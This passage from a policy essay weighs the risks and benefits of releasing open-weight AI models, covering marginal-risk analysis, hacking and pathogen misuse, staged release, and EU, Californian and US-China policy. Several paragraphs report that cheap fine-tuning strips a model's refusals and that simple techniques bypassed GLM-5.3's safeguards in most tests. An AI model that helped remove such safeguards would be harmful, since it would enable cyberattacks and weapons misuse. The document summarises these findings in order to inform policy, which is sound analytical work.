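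Politicians can capture an agency too. The Commerce secretary invited two White House officials to help manage CAISSI, and three of its senior staff were to report to them, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays an account from The Information. Critics told the Associated Press that CAISSI's findings might be altered or muted to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but more money would not make up for the public losing access to unfavourable findings.

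In June, a House committee approved a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make it harder for an administration to close the centre quietly. Congress could also protect the centre's findings by giving the director a fixed term and requiring the centre to publish its test results by a set date, with only the dangerous details removed.

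## Should the release of open-weight models be restricted?

If a regulator finds a dangerous fault in a hosted model, it can order the developer to fix the model or take it offline. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no order to the developer can change or remove the copies people have already downloaded. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the developer can stop offering the download, but users can keep sharing the files. The developer also can't see what people do with the model on their own computers, so it can't spot a pattern of abuse or close a criminal's account.

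Users can also alter an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. In a November report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China put the cost of doing this to GLM-5.3, a model from Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), at a few thousand dollars of computing power. People without the skill to alter a model themselves can download a version that someone else has altered.

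Businesses sometimes weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they retrain it on their own harmless data, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Z.AI wrote the framework with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation.

### What people gain from open weights

Researchers outside the AI companies need a model's weights for some kinds of safety work, such as studying what happens inside the model while it answers a question. Hosted services don't reveal these weights. Kapoor and colleagues add that companies regularly retire hosted models, which makes it impossible to repeat earlier experiments on them. But tracing where a model's biases came from also requires the training data, which most developers of open-weight models keep private.

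Open weights also save money. Training Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million chip-hours, which would cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices, and other firms could build on the models without paying for that training again. The House committees found that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models. The committees wanted companies to stop using them, so their finding is fairly strong evidence that the savings are real.

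A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patients' records elsewhere. The hospital also doesn't depend on the developer staying in business or in favour with a government. When Anthropic withdrew two models from all its users in June 2026, its customers had to find a replacement, but a firm running an open-weight model could have kept using it.

These advantages shrink as models get larger. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Many users therefore rent access from a hosting company and give up some privacy and independence. Competition among hosting companies still keeps the price down, but open weights do little to reduce the power of the few firms that make advanced chips.

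It is less clear whether open weights make the economy more resilient. Kapoor and colleagues expect users to customise their models in different ways, so that fewer products fail at the same time. Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a popular open model can spread to thousands of products, and that its developer can't make anyone install a fix. For security flaws, the second argument seems stronger, because a firm that adapts a model to its own documents will seldom remove a weakness it doesn't know about.

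### The marginal-risk test

Criminals could hack, deceive and search for dangerous information long before language models existed. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask only about a release's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people could already do:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose hackers would cause $10 billion of damage a year with existing tools, and $10.5 billion once a new model is public. The marginal risk is $0.5 billion a year, even if hackers use the new model in every attack. Kapoor and colleagues break the analysis into six steps:

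- Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
- Work out how great the risk is without open models.
- Describe the defences that already exist.
- Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
- Consider how easily people could build new defences.
- State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. The studies might still be right, but on their own they didn't show that open models had made society less safe. The test doesn't always support release. They found a considerable marginal risk from fake intimate images of real people, because users can adapt open image models to depict a particular person and run them on a laptop.

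The estimated added risk of releasing an open model depends on what the model is compared with. It may add a lot to what people can find on the internet but little to what the previous open model could do. If officials always compare a new model with the last one, they can approve a long series of small increases in risk. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 5% raise it by 63% in total.

### Hacking

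In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the risk from attackers looking for flaws in software. Attackers already had automated tools for this, and defenders could use the same tools to find and fix the flaws first. Closed models didn't offer much more protection, since their owners couldn't easily tell a criminal looking for a flaw from an engineer doing the same. They knew of no evidence that anyone had successfully used an open model for such an attack. They assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders.

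Open models have improved a lot since then. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, reports that GLM-5.3 scores about the same on an index of hacking ability as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier.

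*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells a competing product, so the comparison deserves some caution. But the US government's testing centre also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

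Criminals are already using cheaper models. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that the attackers combined ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several large banks and other financial institutions in South Korea within days. The House committees, citing public reports, say the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

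The NCSC also said that these attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The marginal risk may still not be low, because cheaper attacks can do more damage even if each one is ordinary. Suppose one company in 100 has left a known flaw unrepaired. An attacker with $10,000 who spends $1,000 on each attempt can try ten companies and will probably get into none. If AI cuts the cost to $10, the same attacker can try 1,000 companies and can expect to get into ten.

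Open models seem to add more to the risk of hacking than they did in 2024, mainly for organisations that are slow to fix known flaws. If open models disappeared, some attackers would switch to resold access to closed models, so the increase in attacks overstates the risk that open models alone have added.

### Pathogens

The main worry about biological weapons is that a model could help a person or small group with little training carry out an attack. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies, by RAND and OpenAI, in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for an attack, compared with the internet alone. They added that information might not be the main obstacle.

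In mid-2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 novices a set of laboratory tasks related to working with viruses. Some could use language models, while the others had only the internet. About 5% of those with AI and 7% of those without it completed the core tasks. But the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.7 to 2.6, which includes both a slight hindrance and more than a doubling. Models have become much more capable since the trial.

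Defenders can repair software in days, but biological defenses take years to set up. These include screening orders for synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences, which the companies that sell it can do, and stockpiling vaccines, which governments can do. Several developers of closed models now filter requests about biological weapons. An equally capable open model would let people avoid those filters, so its marginal risk relative to a closed model is higher than the trial's comparison with the internet suggests.

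The evidence so far suggests that the marginal risk is small, but this is very uncertain. If a release raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10 million people by one in a million, it would cause ten expected deaths a year. If it raised that chance by one in a thousand, it would cause 10,000. A trial with 153 people is too small to distinguish between these two cases, so its results can't determine whether a model with strong biological abilities should be released.

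### Irreversible mistakes and concentrated power

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argued that some models would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. They thought developers could achieve many of the aims of openness in other ways, such as giving vetted researchers special access or letting the public take part in decisions about a model. Kapoor and colleagues counted the paper's discussion of cyberattacks among the six analyses they judged incomplete.

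The two groups differ mainly about what to do while the evidence is weak. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to show that a release adds risk before anyone treats it as dangerous. Seger and colleagues give more weight to the fact that nobody can undo a release. If a developer waits six months, society loses six months of benefits, but a mistaken release could do far more harm. This is a good reason to wait for a test that is under way, but not to wait indefinitely for proof that a model is safe, since no test could provide it.

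Jeremy Howard warned in 2023 that restricting powerful models would concentrate power. He also thought that many more people would use open models to protect society than to harm it. His second argument is stronger for hacking than for pathogens. Thousands of engineers with a good model can repair software faster than a few hundred can, but thousands of well-meaning biologists can't stop one person from releasing a virus. His point about power is harder to dismiss, because a small group that gained a lasting advantage from AI might be as hard to remove as a published model. Open weights offer only limited protection against this, since the leading companies are still months ahead of open models and companies that publish their models can stop at any time.

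### Would publishing everything end the race?

Gan's model attributes much of the labs' haste to a contest for a commercial prize. Gan found that complete openness would remove their reason to race. If every lab immediately published all its findings about how to make models more capable, the labs would all work from the same frontier. None could get ahead, so each would have the same chance of the prize however fast it worked.

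Publication would also remove the externality between labs. When three labs share a frontier, each lab's work has a third of its usual effect on both the arrival date and the total danger. Because the two effects shrink equally, each lab weighs the whole danger of going faster against the whole benefit, which is the same comparison used to set a common rule. The labs therefore slow down to the pace of that rule, with the same 6% chance of catastrophe.

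This works only if every lab publishes everything without delay. A lab that waits six months regains a head start, which by Gan's figures raises its odds against a rival by 57%. If it keeps some research private, it again has a reason to hurry. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings without publishing their own.

Real open-weight releases fall well short of these conditions. Published weights let others use a model, but they reveal little about how its developer trained it, and the developer has usually begun work on the next one. In Gan's model, a catastrophe is a failure or loss of control at the frontier. This leaves out criminals who misuse what the labs publish, and complete publication would help them most. The result is therefore more useful for explaining why labs race than for deciding whether a particular company should release its weights.

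### Can developers make a release safer?

Testing an open-weight model only as its developer built it would miss much of the danger, because someone may soon alter it. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI altered copies to make them as capable as it could in biology and hacking, then tested them. The altered versions did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High level of danger. They added a little to what was already possible in biology with other open models. OpenAI concluded that it could release the weights.

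Tse and colleagues think developers of powerful open-weight models should always run such worst-case tests. The difference between a model's abilities with and without safeguards tends to grow with the model's size, so testing the protected model becomes more misleading as models improve. Worst-case tests also have limits, since a determined attacker may find something the developer didn't try.

Developers have tried to build safeguards that survive changes to the model, with little success so far. Some trained finished models to forget dangerous knowledge, but Tse and colleagues report that this often only hid the knowledge and that others could easily recover it. Developers' tests of such safeguards can also make them look stronger than they are.

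A more promising approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute did this with text on biological threats. Their models resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing knowledge and performed about as well as before on unrelated tasks. But the models were far smaller than frontier models and could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it. The method would also be hard to apply to hacking, because a model that knows enough to repair software can probably also attack it.

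A developer can also release a model in stages. Tse and colleagues divide models into green, yellow and red zones. A green model's weights can go to everyone, a yellow model should have a restricted or gradual release, and a red model should stay closed. Their example of a gradual release is GLM-5.3. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test the model, then offered it as a hosted service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

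Z.AI was describing its own product, and other testers soon found that it had strong hacking abilities and weak safeguards. A developer can therefore release a model in careful stages and still publish something that others consider dangerous. A staged release protects people only if some test result would make the developer stop and someone other than the developer can check that result.

### What the law requires now

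The EU's AI Act partly exempts open models. Under Article 53, developers of free and open-source general-purpose models don't have to write technical documentation for the authorities or prepare information for firms that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. To qualify, they must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use.

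The Commission's 2025 guidelines interpret the open-source exemption narrowly. A developer loses it if it charges for the model, allows only research use or requires very large customers to obtain a separate licence. Some Chinese developers have recently added such a requirement for large customers, according to the House committees, so their models may no longer count as open-source in the EU.

The exemption ends at the systemic-risk tier, where open and closed models have the same duties. This is sensible in principle, but some important open models fall below the tier's compute threshold. DeepSeek's R1, which drew worldwide attention in January 2025, builds on a model with 37 billion active parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The Commission could still designate such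 a model as posing systemic risk.

Open-source systems are also exempt from the Act unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to the disclosure duties, so the recruitment firm in Lyon could not avoid the high-risk rules by making its tool open source.

California's SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Under its definitions, letting others copy or modify a frontier model counts as deploying it, so the developer must publish the same report as for a hosted model. The law includes a simple version of the marginal-risk test, which excludes risks from information a model provides if the public can find much the same information from a source other than an AI model. Because other AI models don't count as sources, developers can't defend each release by pointing to the previous one. But SB 53 doesn't stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model if the developer reports honestly and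 follows its own framework.

### Comparing the policies

Governments have a range of options between leaving open-weight releases alone and banning some of them.

| Policy | What it involves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Developers decide what to publish | Nobody has to look for dangers before an irreversible step |
| Monitoring | Officials track abilities and misuse, and prepare to act | The evidence may arrive after the release |
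| Tests before release | Developers test the most dangerous version that others could make | A bad result changes nothing unless it can stop the release |
| Delayed release | Defenders get the model months before the public | It helps little where defences take years |
| Liability | Developers pay for harm their models contribute to | Victims may be unable to trace the model or collect the money |
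| A capability limit | Nobody may publish models above a set level of danger | Officials must measure the danger, and foreign models may exceed the limit |

In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence either to justify restricting open-weight models or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government monitor these models by collecting evidence and comparing it with agreed warning signs, and be ready to act.

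The advice to monitor open-weight models was reasonable in 2024, when most studies had not shown a marginal risk. Bengio and colleagues call the difficulty with this advice an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed. Monitoring suits harms that build up gradually, such as ordinary hacking, because officials can respond before most of the damage occurs. It is a poor defence against a pathogen because the first clear evidence could be an attack.

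Mandatory testing costs little compared with training a frontier model, and it would give monitors results to review before a release. A testing requirement also needs a rule for what happens after the tests. The emergency powers in the proposed FRONTIER Act could stop a developer from publishing weights, but after publication they could apply only to copies that the developer or a hosting company controls.

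Delaying the release of open-weight models is most useful against hacking. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, its first model able to build sophisticated attacks by itself, and trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. If organisations repair half of their remaining flaws every two months, one in eight would remain after a six-month delay. Open models already lag closed ones by about six months, but this gap is unplanned and could shrink.

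Liability is a weaker tool for open models than for hosted ones. A criminal's computer may hold the only record of which model helped with an attack, and the developer can argue that someone else removed the model's safeguards. If courts made developers pay for every misuse, small companies and universities would probably stop releasing even safe models. The EU's new product liability rules exclude free software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that puts such software into its own product is still liable for defects, which places the cost on a business that can test the product and buy insurance.

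A capability limit would prevent the most harm if officials could set it correctly. Tse and colleagues suggest stricter checks as an open model approaches or passes the best closed ones. To judge the risk of misuse, it makes more sense to compare a model with the strongest one whose weights are already public. Banning an American model weaker than GLM-5.3 would deprive its users of a useful product and barely hinder hackers, who could download GLM-5.3 instead. But if a model were the first to give novices serious help with pathogens, a ban could keep that help out of reach for months or years.

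### When the strongest open models are Chinese

American and European officials can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights and have little chance of stopping criminals from downloading them. They have more influence over hosting companies and cloud providers. Few criminals own the hardware to run the largest models, but they can rent it. At $2 an hour per chip, 16 chips cost $32 an hour. Cloud providers could check who their customers are and respond to reports of abuse. However, users who care about privacy would object to closer monitoring, and some criminals would go to providers in other countries.

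The chairs of the two House committees, Republicans Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, were mainly concerned about American companies' dependence on China. In their report of 20 November 2026, they compared open-weight models to the network equipment that Huawei and ZTE sold cheaply in the United States. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. They feared models would be harder to remove than the equipment, because a company can download one, rename it and build it into a product without saying where it came from.

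Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*, lists several of the report's 12 recommendations. The chairs would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They would also create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, and start an American open-weight initiative. A bill advancing in Congress in September would similarly promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

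A ban on use in federal contracts could reduce the danger that a model with hidden flaws ends up in an important system, because contractors have a lot to lose and the government can inspect them. But it would do nothing about misuse, since an attacker doesn't need a federal contract. If the American initiative succeeded, it would give attackers another capable model. The chairs' plan is therefore better understood as industrial and security policy than as a way to limit the misuse of open models.

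China's government could do much more to limit Chinese releases, and it has considered doing so. Its commerce ministry held meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting overseas access to the most advanced models, including open ones, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Two people familiar with the talks said any limits might apply only to future models. In May, a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed risk tiers for open-source AI. Developers of basic tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay closed or inside China.

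According to Webster, Beijing has allowed open releases so far because they have put Chinese technology into products around the world and brought start-ups attention and investment. Because Chinese companies are short of advanced chips, they also benefit when customers run the models on their own hardware. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could change the government's mind, but doubts that fear of political dissent will, since the government already monitors the internet closely.

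Webster wrote this in August 2026, when British and American testers still rated the hacking abilities of leading Chinese models as far behind the frontier. GLM-5.3 appeared soon afterwards. A model that can attack a bank in Seoul is also a threat to Chinese banks, so the Chinese government now has a stronger reason of its own to hold back the next model.

This gives China and the United States some common ground, although each would want the other to stop first. Neither country would lose much trade or prestige by agreeing not to publish models that substantially help novices make pathogens. Such an agreement would also be much easier to verify than a limit on training, which a company can break in secret. Anyone can download and test a published model, so a violation would soon be discovered, though too late to recall the model.
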